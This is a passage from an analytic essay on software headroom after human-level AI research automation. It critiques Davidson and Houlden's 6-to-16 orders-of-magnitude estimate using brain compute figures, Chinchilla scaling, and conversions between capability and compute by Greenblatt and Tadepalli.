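| One GPT-4 forward pass | 10¹² | 16 OOMs |
| One month | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 7.6 OOMs |
| One year | 3 × 10²¹ | 6.5 OOMs |
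| 30 years | 10²³ | 5 OOMs |

Even a month of perfectly chosen lessons would use up most of the distance between 10²⁸ and the implausibly low floor. This isn't a strict bound, because a system might use only a small part of its network for its first lessons, or skim some of the material. But it suggests that fixed-capability headroom much above 8 OOMs would require something more unusual than good teaching.

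Any such floor also depends on which compute the forecaster counts. A developer who copies a finished model needs no training compute, so if a finished model counted as software, the headroom would be infinite. Milder versions of the problem are harder to rule out. Davidson and Houlden mention that an AI could write knowledge directly into a new system, so that the system never has to learn it. Whoever worked out that knowledge used compute, and unless the forecaster adds it to the total, the apparent saving is only a transfer, as with distillation.

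### A human-level system on a gaming card

Byrnes's main claim is a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023, with Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, would be enough to run an AI at human speed with the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann. The estimate is for about three years after researchers learn how to build such an AI, and assumes they spend that time making it efficient.

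Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's signal count but thinks the true figure is lower, closer to 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals a second, and that one FLOP per signal is enough. He then reduces the estimate by roughly another factor of 100, admittedly without justification, because programmers who understood how the brain learns could write the method directly instead of simulating neurons. He compares this to emulating a 1990 games console that ran at 3 megahertz. A perfect emulation took a PC running at 3 gigahertz, a thousand times faster, but emulators good enough to play the same games ran at 25 megahertz. He regards 10¹⁴ FLOP per second as a very conservative upper bound, and the RTX 4090 manages 8.3 × 10¹³.

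Memory is the weaker part of the case. Byrnes first argued that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, which would fit in the card's 24 gigabytes. In 2024 he raised this to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. Byrnes kept his 75% estimate because he had left room for error and thinks researchers would work around a memory shortage. When he wrote, the median forecast for human-parity AI on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 3.5 OOMs higher than his figure.

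None of this settles how much compute training would take. Byrnes notes that raising an engineer to age 20 takes about 20 times as much brain compute as one year of that engineer's work. For AI, he cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, that the ratio might be several hundred million. A year at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At the human ratio, training would take 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is 5.2 OOMs below the figure for ASARA and about 24 years of work for a single RTX 4090. At a ratio of 300 million, it would take about 10³⁰ FLOP, a hundred times the ASARA figure. So someone can accept all of Byrnes's claims about gaming PCs and still think that training a human-level AI will always require a giant data centre.

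### Where the count starts

The 10²⁸ FLOP on the other side of the comparison is also an assumption. According to Bhatia, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, took nearly 10²⁷ FLOP to train, more than 50 million times as much as the company's first GPT model in 2018. Axios reports that the training run was OpenAI's largest so far and used more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The previous record in Epoch AI's published figures was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4.

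Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, developers would get from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP in a little under a year and a half, so Davidson and Houlden's figure corresponds to a large run in early 2028. If ASARA arrives before then on 10²⁷ FLOP, it will be 3 OOMs less efficient than human learning, compared with 5 OOMs if it takes until 10²⁹. A later ASARA would leave more room for improvement at fixed capability because it would start out less efficient.

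The 4 OOMs are measured from the software that developers will have when they train ASARA. If better software keeps cutting the compute needed for a given result threefold a year, today's software would need nearly five times as much compute to produce the same system, and the gap measured from today would be about 4.7 OOMs. The largest training run is also not always the right starting point. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, so a developer's most capable model may not be the one trained with the most compute.

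### Which human level?

So far "human level" has stood for a single point on the capability axis, but the sources above mean different things by it. Byrnes means the ability to do original science as well as von Neumann, while Davidson and Houlden mean the ability to replace the researchers at an AI company. Byrnes suspects that he disagrees with the Metaculus forecasters partly because their test is much easier, and he thinks an oversized language model might pass it by brute force. Axios reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch of Astra that he personally believes the company has reached AGI, but he left it to users to decide.

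How close Astra seems to human-level AI depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, after helping to solve problems that had been open for years. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives success rates on this index of about 21% for Astra and 41.3% for the company's own Claude Fable 5.2. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, so scores are rising fast, but no model yet succeeds on half of the projects.

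If "human level" means research mathematics, the headroom estimate can therefore start from a known number. Developers have reached that level with 10²⁷ FLOP or less, which is at most 3 OOMs more than the compute of a human lifetime. No one has yet trained a model that reliably does ordinary freelance work, so if "human level" means that, both the starting point and the headroom are forecasts.

The minimum compute also depends on the task. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who said in 2018 that playing chess much better than any human takes a brain far smaller than an insect's. By Byrnes's rough check, a superhuman chess program needs fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses. Superhuman chess therefore needs far less compute than 30 years of human brain activity. Christiano also thought it conceivable that a system no smarter than a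 crow, but designed for science, would outcompete people at science. If he is right, the compute needed for human-level research could be well below 10²⁴ FLOP, even if the compute needed to do everything a person can do is not.

Finally, a test score depends on how long the model runs on each task. Anthropic obtained the 41.3% with Fable 5.2 set to high effort, which uses more compute on each project. At a lower setting, the system produced by the same training run could count as less capable. Two forecasters who agree on the test and the pass mark can therefore still estimate different headroom if one allows the model an hour per task and the other allows a week.

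## Headroom at fixed compute: how capable a given budget could become

A human expert's 30 years of learning take about 10²⁴ FLOP. Better software could probably do much more with the same amount, because people learn from whatever material they happen to encounter and evolution had to build the brain out of living cells. Davidson and Houlden's Forethought paper has the most detailed estimate of the room for improvement. They list seven ways to improve on human learning, guess a factor for each, and conclude that the effective limit is 4 to 10 OOMs beyond the brain. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs between ASARA and human learning gives their total of 6 to 16 OOMs.

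### The seven factors

Three of the factors concern the quantity, relevance and quality of the data that people learn from. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, at one piece per second, which is very little for a network of that size. Much of that data is irrelevant to any particular job. An expert in machine learning does at most eight hours of focused study a day, and has spent some of that time on other subjects, such as poetry and history. The relevant material could also be much better. A gifted teacher already speeds up learning, and AI could prepare even better lessons, including demonstrations of work beyond human ability.

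Another three concern the brain itself. Its signals travel slowly, it cannot reuse one set of connection strengths in several places as a Transformer does, and each synapse adjusts itself using only local information. Human ability also varies a lot, so combining the best mutations and continuing in the same direction might add more than 100 IQ points. Evolution also searches blindly, which is why the giraffe has a nerve that runs down its neck and back up, ending close to where it started. It may have missed better learning algorithms too.

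The last factor is coordination. People have to work together through language, while copies of an AI could pass their internal activations directly to one another.

| Improvement on human learning | Factor | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| More data for the size of the network | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 |
| More relevant data | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better data | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 |
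| Going beyond the variation between humans | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Total | | 4 to 14 |

The factors measure improvement over the brain, not over ASARA, so they include some advantages that current models already have, such as reusing their weights and not relying on local learning rules. On Davidson and Houlden's assumptions, ASARA needs 10,000 times as much training compute as a person despite these advantages, so it must be much worse than the brain in other respects. The best software would combine the strengths of ASARA and the brain.

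Davidson and Houlden cut the top of the range from 14 OOMs to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high to them and because they might have counted some gains twice. Overlaps are easy to find. For example, a learning rule that adjusts the whole network at once both removes a physical constraint of the brain and is a better learning algorithm. The size of the cut is harder to justify. An early version of the paper gave the sum as 12, and when a reader added up the factors and got 14, Davidson corrected the sum but did not change the 10. Double counting would also inflate the bottom of the range, which stayed at 4.

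A better argument for lowering the top figure of 14 OOMs is that it assumes all seven factors are at their highest values at once. Suppose instead that each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, measured in OOMs, and that the factors are independent. Their sum then averages 9 OOMs, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so it usually falls between about 7 and 11. On these assumptions, 10 is a sensible upper figure, but 4 is much too low for the lower one. Two-thirds of the variance comes from the first factor, so the argument about the brain's lack of data matters more than the other six.

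### The label "upwards"

Davidson and Houlden count all of these OOMs as upward limits. They explain in a footnote that the downward limits could be much smaller, because nobody could train AGI with the compute of one GPT-4 forward pass.

This is a good reason to expect different limits in the two directions, but it doesn't show that the seven factors measure the upward limit. That depends on the argument behind each factor, and the argument behind the largest factor is about saving compute.

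### The undertrained brain

That argument relies on a formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the DeepMind paper that introduced a language model called Chinchilla:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*L* is the model's prediction error, *N* is its number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that it is trained on. *E* is the error that remains however large the model and its dataset become. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the data grows. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants that researchers estimate by training many models of different sizes.

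Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP, so with a fixed budget, a larger model has to train on less data. A huge model with little data wastes compute, because the second term of its loss is already close to zero while the third is still large. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the two exponents are about equal in practice, which keeps the best ratio of data to parameters nearly constant as budgets grow. That ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, as in Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. GPT-3 had only one or two tokens per parameter, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls such models undertrained, meaning too large for the data they received.

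Davidson and Houlden treat each synapse as a parameter and each second of experience as a token. By that count, the brain gets one token for every 100,000 synapses, which would make it far more undertrained than GPT-3. They estimated from a graph that a model with the same error as the brain could take over 5 orders of magnitude less compute. The researcher Tamay Besiroglu then wrote code to calculate the gain properly and got 4.5 orders of magnitude.

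*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to a different collection of text. Its constants are about 521 for *A*, about 1,488 for *B*, and 0.353 for both exponents. With these constants, the brain's size term is 0.006 and its data term is 0.997, so nearly all of the avoidable error comes from a shortage of data. The model that reaches the same total error with the least compute has equal size and data terms of about 0.5 each.

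| | Brain | Cheapest model with the same error |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters or synapses | 10¹⁴ | 3.6 × 10⁸ |
| Pieces of data | 10⁹ | 7 × 10⁹ |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ |

The model is 280,000 times smaller than the brain and learns from 7 times as much data, so it needs about 40,000 times less compute, or 4.6 OOMs. The error is the same in both columns by construction, so this is an estimate of fixed-capability headroom. Davidson and Houlden also describe it that way, referring to a model "with the same performance as the brain".

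It is hard to believe as a literal claim about human-level AI. A network with 360 million connections would be smaller than a honey bee's brain, and 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP is less than a hundredth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The formula's constants come from language models, and Davidson and Houlden warn that the brain might scale completely differently. The formula is unreliable even for language models far from the ones used to fit it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) used it to predict the error of larger models from smaller ones and found that the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. The brain is also far from these models, with more than 1,000 times as many connections as Chinchilla has parameters and about 100,000 times less data per connection than GPT-3 had per parameter.

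The result also depends on what counts as a piece of data. One per second is a convenient choice, but someone who looks around a room for a second could take in much more than one token's worth of information. With 10 pieces per second, the same constants give a saving of 3.6 OOMs, and with 100 they give 2.7. Davidson and Houlden's range of 1 to 5 OOMs allows for this, but their calculated value is near the top of that range.

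The brain's undertraining also isn't necessarily a defect. As *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses, twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio only when the goal is the lowest error from a fixed amount of training compute. An animal can't spend thousands of years learning, so if it can get enough food for a larger brain, extra synapses may be the best way to learn more from the years it has.

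### The other six factors

The two gains in relevance and quality of data could count as downward (less compute for the same capability) or upward (more capability for the same compute). If two-thirds of a student's time goes on irrelevant material, leaving it out gives the same expertise for a third of the compute. Replacing it with relevant material gives a better expert for the same compute, but someone has to find or produce three times as much relevant material. Demonstrations of superhuman work belong on the upward side, since they are of little use to a developer who only wants to match a human expert. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that producing good data may take a lot of compute, which neither count includes unless the forecaster adds it.

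Freedom from the brain's physical constraints and a better learning algorithm could also reduce compute or raise capability. Davidson and Houlden describe what the brain cannot do and then guess a factor, without saying whether they hold capability or compute fixed. Their most extreme example of a better algorithm, writing knowledge directly into a system, mainly saves training, so it fits better as a reduction in compute. They also note that chips have their own constraints, such as the time it takes to fetch numbers from memory.

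Of the seven, human variation points most clearly upward. Two adults of the same age have done roughly the same amount of computation, but one may be far better at mathematics. This difference partly reflects education as well as genes. The extrapolation beyond existing people is much less certain, as is the factor of 3 to 10, which comes from a rough conversion of IQ points into learning compute.

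Coordination gains are upward too, but better communication makes a team of systems more capable without making any single system more capable. Running the team also takes compute that the training budget leaves out. An OOM from coordination therefore belongs in the sum only if the forecaster measures the capability of teams throughout, including teams that use the reference software.

Under this sorting, 1 to 5 of the 4 to 14 OOMs rest on arguments about saving compute, 1 to 2 rest on arguments about gaining capability, and the remaining 2 to 7 could be either. At the high end, arguments specifically about gaining capability support only 2 of the 14 OOMs. The label may still be right, but only if compute savings at human level turn into equally large capability gains above it.

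### When the OOMs can be added

Compute savings and capability gains can be added if the scaling curves are parallel. Suppose a cure for undertraining saves 4.6 OOMs at human level, and better coordination adds another OOM of capability. Together they give 5.6 OOMs of upward headroom if the cure also saves 4.6 OOMs at the higher capability. If it saves less there, the total is too high.

This can be checked for undertraining with the formula for prediction error. Spending the brain's budget of 6 × 10²³ FLOP at the best ratio of data to parameters gives a network with about 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion pieces of data, almost exactly the size of Chinchilla. The avoidable error drops from 1.003 to 0.155. The fixed-compute headroom is how much more compute an undertrained learner would need to reach that lower error, which depends on how the learner grows.

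| How the undertrained learner uses extra compute | Fixed-capability headroom | Fixed-compute headroom |
|---|---|---|
| More synapses and more data in equal proportion | 4.6 OOMs | 4.6 OOMs |
| More data only | 4.6 OOMs | 2.3 OOMs |
| More synapses only | 4.6 OOMs | infinite |

In the first row, the learner always has 100,000 synapses for each piece of data. It is equally wasteful at every scale, so its curve is parallel to the best one. In the second, the brain stays the same size and learns for longer. It becomes less undertrained as data accumulates, and after about 6,600 years it reaches the lower error with 220 times its original compute. In the last row, a person still learns for only 30 years, and no number of extra synapses can make up for the missing data.

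Davidson and Houlden need to express the gain in terms of ASARA's software rather than the brain's. AI developers usually increase model size and data together, as in the first row, so converting 4.6 OOMs of savings into 4.6 OOMs of capability is reasonable if brain-like learning improves with scale at the same rate as ASARA's software. Nobody has measured that rate for the brain. If brain-like learning improved twice as fast per OOM, the same saving would be worth 9.2 OOMs of capability, and if it improved half as fast, 2.3 OOMs.

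The upward version also needs far more data. Matching the brain takes 7 billion data points, or about 220 years of experience at one per second, while using the full budget takes 1.4 trillion, or about 44,000 years. ASARA's budget of 10²⁸ FLOP would need more than 100 times that. A developer who runs out of useful data before reaching the required amount will gain less capability at fixed compute than the formula predicts, even if the saving at human level is real.

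There is no formula to check for the other factors. Davidson and Houlden assume that each doubling of effective compute will keep adding as much capability as it has in recent years. They say this could be too optimistic if good data becomes expensive to make, or too pessimistic if someone finds an architecture that scales better. Past software gains give some reason to doubt that the curves are parallel. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the work by Gundlach and colleagues, reports that innovations whose gains grow with scale account for most of the past decade's improvement in pre-training efficiency. If future improvements follow the same pattern, savings at human level will understate the gains above it, and the upward total could be higher than the sum of the factors.

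### Sixteen OOMs in each direction

The total of 6 to 16 OOMs looks very different in the two directions. The table starts from 10²⁸ FLOP for training ASARA and includes the simulation's median of 11 OOMs.

| Total headroom | Downwards: compute to train ASARA (FLOP) | Time a brain takes to do as much | Upwards: compute the original software would need (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 OOMs | 10²² | 4 months | 10³⁴ |
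| 11 OOMs | 10¹⁷ | 100 seconds | 10³⁹ |
| 16 OOMs | 10¹² | a thousandth of a second | 10⁴⁴ |

At fixed capability, 16 OOMs would reduce ASARA's training to 10¹² FLOP, about one GPT-4 forward pass. Davidson and Houlden call exactly this impossible, so the top of their range makes sense only at fixed compute. Without the cut from 14 to 10 OOMs, the total would have reached 20 OOMs. ASARA's training would then take 10⁸ FLOP, a hundredth of what Carlsmith's example image classifier uses to label one picture.

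The median reduction is also unattainable unless learning can be extraordinarily fast. It would leave only as much computation as a brain performs in 100 seconds, and no known method could give a system an expert's knowledge with that little. At the low end, a reduction of 6 OOMs would leave 10²² FLOP, or four months of brain activity. Reducing compute that far is conceivable with excellent lessons and a better learning algorithm. The 6 to 16 range as it stands is therefore a poor guide to how little compute human-level AI could need, because most of it describes reductions that are almost certainly unavailable.

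Ruling out the downward version doesn't confirm the upward one. The upward figure passes the test because it has no comparably obvious limit, but no one can train anything with 10⁴⁴ FLOP, and ASARA's software might stop improving long before that scale.

### Could the factors be much larger?

One critic of the paper asked why a better learning algorithm should be worth a factor of 3 to 30 and not 300, or 3 million. The critic also saw nothing to rule out factors far above 300 for data quality. Known physical limits hardly help, because they set the minimum energy a computation needs, not how much a program can learn from it. A fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of programs, so a best one must exist, but that number is too large to give a useful upper bound.

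Davidson largely conceded the point. He said the learning-algorithm factor essentially covered all other possible improvements and was especially poorly grounded. He had added it after a reviewer pointed out that further improvements might exist, because omitting it would have made the estimate too conservative. He asked various people how software might improve on the brain and by how much, then had others review their guesses. He agreed that the real uncertainty was wider than the range in the simulation. Davidson and Houlden now say that the factors for physical constraints and fundamental improvements could plausibly exceed their upper values.

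He argued that the estimates contain some evidence. He could have found no large improvements on the brain in his interviews, but he found several, and readers can follow the reasoning for undertraining, relevance and human variation. These points have some merit, but those three factors add up to 2 to 7 OOMs, and up to 5 of those come from the undertraining calculation. The other four factors, including the two with the least obvious upper bounds, are mostly guesses about how large an improvement sounds plausible.

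Davidson and Houlden are themselves cautious because gains this large would far exceed anything in the history of AI software. The best example they cite is a fall of 2 OOMs over three years in the compute needed to match GPT-2's performance. Davidson later agreed that, because this is a downward gain, it is weaker evidence against a high upward limit. The reader who had corrected the sum didn't find 14 OOMs so extreme, because the cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors started out much worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas the 14 OOMs start from the brain.

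He suggested energy efficiency as a fairer comparison. The brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts, which is 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. Forethought's March 2025 note estimates that ordinary computing could reach about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule before hitting Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. On these figures, technology could beat the brain's energy efficiency by about 6 OOMs. This comparison doesn't directly measure learning efficiency, but it is a case where evolution left a lot of room for improvement despite strong selection pressure to save energy.

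Davidson also reran the simulation with the upper limit set at 16 OOMs beyond human learning instead of 10. The chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one year barely changed, because progress that fast doesn't require a distant limit. The chance of compressing more than ten years into one rose from around 15% to around 25%, and the chance of compressing more than 15 years into four months rose from almost zero to about 10%.

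## Converting capability gains into orders of magnitude

Fixed-compute headroom is a gain in capability, so expressing it in OOMs requires an exchange rate between capability and compute. The practice goes back at least to 2020, when Ajeya Cotra forecast AGI from the amount of compute its training might take. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) recounts that Cotra treated future algorithmic progress as equivalent to extra training compute. Forecasters now use several exchange rates, which can give very different values for the same gain.

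### Extending the scaling curve

The definition of fixed-compute headroom already provides one conversion rate, which measures a capability gain by the extra compute the reference software would need to match it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies measure their progress roughly this way. In his hypothetical example, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The scaling curve for its 2025 algorithms shows that it would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model with those algorithms, so it reports a gain of about 3 times.

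Davidson thinks this is slightly too high for a forecast with fixed compute, because some algorithms work better in larger runs. The company should instead train a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and 10²⁵ FLOP, and look that model up on the 2025 curve. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, the gain is a factor of 2.5, or 0.4 OOMs.

To measure 0.4 OOMs, the company only has to extend its curve slightly beyond its largest run. A headroom of 11 OOMs, the median in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, requires extending ASARA's curve from 10²⁸ to 10³⁹ FLOP. Training compute grew by less than 8 OOMs between OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-6 Astra, and the software changed many times in between. Nobody has observed the curve for a single set of software even over that range. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns against such extrapolation, because compute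 and algorithms complement each other and their marginal value may not last if only one of them grows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the two as interchangeable, but adds that this is valid only if algorithmic progress is equally useful at every scale.

The result also depends on what the curve measures. Pretraining loss, the error in predicting text, doesn't reflect anything a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches it to solve problems and write code (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

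The step from GPT-4o to o3 shows no gain when measured by loss, but a gain of 22 points on what appears to be the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one number. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses Epoch AI's work to estimate how the ECI rises with effective compute, and its estimate works out to about 15 points per order of magnitude (OOM). At that rate, 22 points correspond to about 1.5 OOMs, although some of the gain came from using more compute for reinforcement learning rather than from better software.

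### Standard deviations and ranks

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt proposes a conversion rate based on differences between people. He guesses that each OOM of effective compute gained through better software would provide 3 times as many copies, each thinking 1.25 times as fast and ranking 20 times higher among human professionals. Moving from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 100th is a tenfold rise in rank. The best engineer can rise tenfold by becoming as good as the best engineer on ten Earths.

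Greenblatt prefers another version, in which each OOM adds about 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) of ability within a profession, along with the same gains in copies and speed. In a profession of 2 million people whose ability follows a normal distribution, someone 1 SD above the median ranks about 300,000th, someone 4 SDs above ranks 63rd, and someone 5 SDs above would be slightly better than the best person in the field.

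His evidence for this rate varies considerably:

| Comparison | SDs per OOM |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams | 0.7 to 1 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 in programming and mathematics contests | about 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, during training | 2 to 4 |
| People with larger and smaller brains | 2 to 6 |

GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 SDs on the SAT, 1.2 on the LSAT and 1.9 on AP Calculus. Greenblatt estimates the overall improvement at about 1 SD, with 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. In the contests, each of OpenAI's three models was about 1 SD better than the one before. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thinks a similar increase from o1-preview to o1 is plausible.

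That tenfold increase covers only reinforcement learning, which may have been a small part of total compute. If o3 used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and o1 used a tenth as much for reinforcement learning, then total compute rose only 1.8-fold from o1 to o3, and the same improvement implies nearly 4 SDs per OOM. Greenblatt thinks it is mostly reasonable to count only reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning drove most of the gains on this kind of task.

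AlphaGo Zero improved from about the level of the 1,000th best human player to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of one training run. That is a gain of about 1.9 SDs for less than three times the compute, but comparing two moments in the same run can make progress look too fast. The estimate from brains extrapolates a correlation in which people with brains 12% larger than average score about 0.3 SDs higher on IQ tests. A tenfold larger brain is about 20 steps of 12%, which gives 6 SDs. Greenblatt lowers this estimate for several reasons, including that a tenfold larger AI model would also need more training data, and he gives the comparison little weight.

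So 1.2 is a judgement that leans towards the results from language models, raised a little for the other evidence and for the higher returns Greenblatt expects after ASARA. It also assumes that developers split their gains between skill, speed and copies. If they put everything into skill, he expects perhaps 1.3 or 1.4 SDs per OOM.

The versions based on rank and SDs roughly agree within the human range but diverge above it. Suppose a system as good as the 10th best of 2 million people, or 4.4 SDs above the median, gains 6 OOMs. The SD rate takes it to 11.6 SDs. The rank rate improves its rank by a factor of 64 million, which corresponds to only about 7.4 SDs on a normal distribution. The disagreement is even larger when converting a capability level into OOMs of headroom. For the same system, reaching 11.6 SDs requires 6 OOMs at the SD rate and about 20 OOMs at the rank rate.

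Greenblatt uses the SD rate above the human range because of Go. He guesses that the best Go program anyone could now train with 10²⁵ FLOP would be 3 to 8 OOMs past the point where programs began to beat the best player, and would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. His guess counts against the rank rate in Go, but AI research may have steeper diminishing returns. Human performance also can't be used to calibrate either rate beyond the level of the best human.

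### What 100 IQ points are worth

Human variation, one of the seven factors in the Forethought paper, depends entirely on a rate for converting capability into compute. In a footnote, Davidson and Houlden estimate that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning adds about 30 IQ points. At that rate, the factor's gain of 100 points is equivalent to 3.3 doublings, or 10 times the compute, which is the top of the range they give for it.

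Davidson and Houlden assume that one OOM is equivalent to 100 IQ points, or about 6.7 SDs, since IQ tests are scaled so that 15 points are 1 SD. This is slightly above the highest rate that Greenblatt gets from brain size. At his preferred rate of 1.2 SDs per OOM, 100 points are equivalent to 5.6 OOMs. If all the effort goes into skill, they are equivalent to about 5 OOMs.

Both rates can be right, because they may describe different scaling curves. The footnote concerns how human ability rises with the computation a person does while learning, whereas most of Greenblatt's evidence concerns how AI models improve with training. Estimating the headroom after ASARA requires the rate for ASARA's software. If that software gains 1.2 SDs per OOM, as Greenblatt expects, human variation contributes over 5 OOMs instead of 0.5 to 1, and the seven factors add up to about 9 to 19 OOMs beyond the brain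 instead of 4 to 14.

The comparison is rough, however. IQ points describe the general population, while Greenblatt's SDs are meant to describe people within a profession, who have already passed exams and job interviews. If the SD of IQ within a profession were 10 points instead of the population's 15, 100 points would be 10 of the profession's SDs and worth more than 8 OOMs. Being one SD better at a job is also not the same as having an IQ one SD higher. IQ scores are derived from a person's rank among other people, so a score 100 points above the best existing people has no clear meaning.

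### Counting capability as extra copies

Davidson and Houlden's simulation uses a single number for software to represent AI that needs less compute, runs faster or is smarter. They define this number as doubling when developers can run twice as many copies of an AI on the same compute, or when any other improvement speeds up AI progress by as much as doubling the copies would. A smarter AI researcher therefore counts as the number of earlier AI researchers that would be equally useful.

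To apply this rule, Davidson and Houlden first ask what happens when training efficiency doubles. The developer can train a more capable model. Toy machine learning experiments suggest that this gain in capability is worth about 1.2 doublings of the number of copies, while studies of human productivity suggest about 2. The model also takes about √2 times less compute to run, which adds half a doubling. The totals are 1.7 and 2.5 doublings, and Davidson and Houlden settle on 2.

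Epoch AI finds that training efficiency doubles every 8 or 9 months. Davidson and Houlden shorten this to 6 months because Epoch's estimate leaves out improvements made after pretraining. They count each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software, so they estimate that software doubles every 3 months.

This factor of 2 doubles their first estimate of *r*, the return on research effort, from 1.4 to 2.8. Several other adjustments then bring it down to 1.2. Without the factor of 2, *r* would start below 1 with the same adjustments, and progress would slow down from the beginning.

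A reader of Forethought's paper objected that perhaps no number of ordinary researchers, working in parallel for a month, could match a superintelligent one. Davidson replied that the model needs a much weaker assumption. A researcher one standard deviation more productive might speed up progress by 1.5 times, as much as tripling the number of researchers would. If each further standard deviation does the same, the simulation gives the right pace, even when it counts a genius as an absurdly large number of ordinary people. He admits that adding real copies would eventually stop helping, but hopes that the error from ignoring this roughly cancels out the error from treating intelligence as extra copies.

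He also checked the rate against other evidence. His median settings imply that ten times as much effective training compute speeds up research by a factor of 4, the same as having 100 times as many copies. He combined Greenblatt's estimates with a survey of AI researchers about how much faster a laboratory staffed by top experts would be, and got a speedup of only 2.2. In the simulation, 14 times as many copies would have the same effect. An OOM of training efficiency is therefore worth 2 OOMs of copies on his median settings and about 1.1 on the survey-based estimate. The survey-based figure may be too low, because Greenblatt assumes that developers use part of each OOM for copies and speed.

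Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, rejects the idea that enough copies can always replace ability. On that idea, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. The tasks complement each other, so the ones that only people can do hold back the rest. With unlimited copies, total research can rise to at most

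(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the human researchers could do alone. Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ measures how easily one task can make up for another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ, the limit is about 6 times when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 times when it can do 90%. A company at 50% cannot get a hundredfold increase from copies, so an improvement that takes it to 90% has no finite price in copies. The same thing happens when the reference software levels off below the target capability.

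Davidson and Houlden avoid this bottleneck by starting from ASARA, which can already do every research task. At that point, Tadepalli's formula treats extra copies as simple additions to the workforce. But the formula doesn't cover tasks that ASARA and people both do badly and a smarter system would do well. The example of the students still applies to those tasks.

### The ceiling in the simulation

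Davidson and Houlden estimate that the effective limit is 6 to 16 OOMs of training efficiency away, but the quantity that doubles in their program is software, which they measure in copies. In a footnote, they convert the OOMs to doublings by treating each OOM as one year of AI progress and assuming 4 doublings of effective compute per year. The median of 11 years becomes 44 doublings.

These are doublings of effective training compute. Each corresponds to two software doublings, so the program needs a ceiling of 88 software doublings. The footnote doesn't include this conversion, but the published results suggest that the program accounts for it somehow. Software doubles four times a year at the recent pace, and Davidson and Houlden attribute half of AI progress to software, so a year of overall progress corresponds to 8 software doublings, and ten years to 80. If the program allowed only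 4 software doublings per year of overall progress, even the highest ceiling, 16 years, would be only 64 doublings away, and no simulation could produce ten years of progress, but 18% of them do so within one year.

The difference matters less for moderate forecasts. With the median inputs, their program gives about 4 years of progress in the first year if the ceiling is 88 software doublings away and about 3 if it is 44 away.

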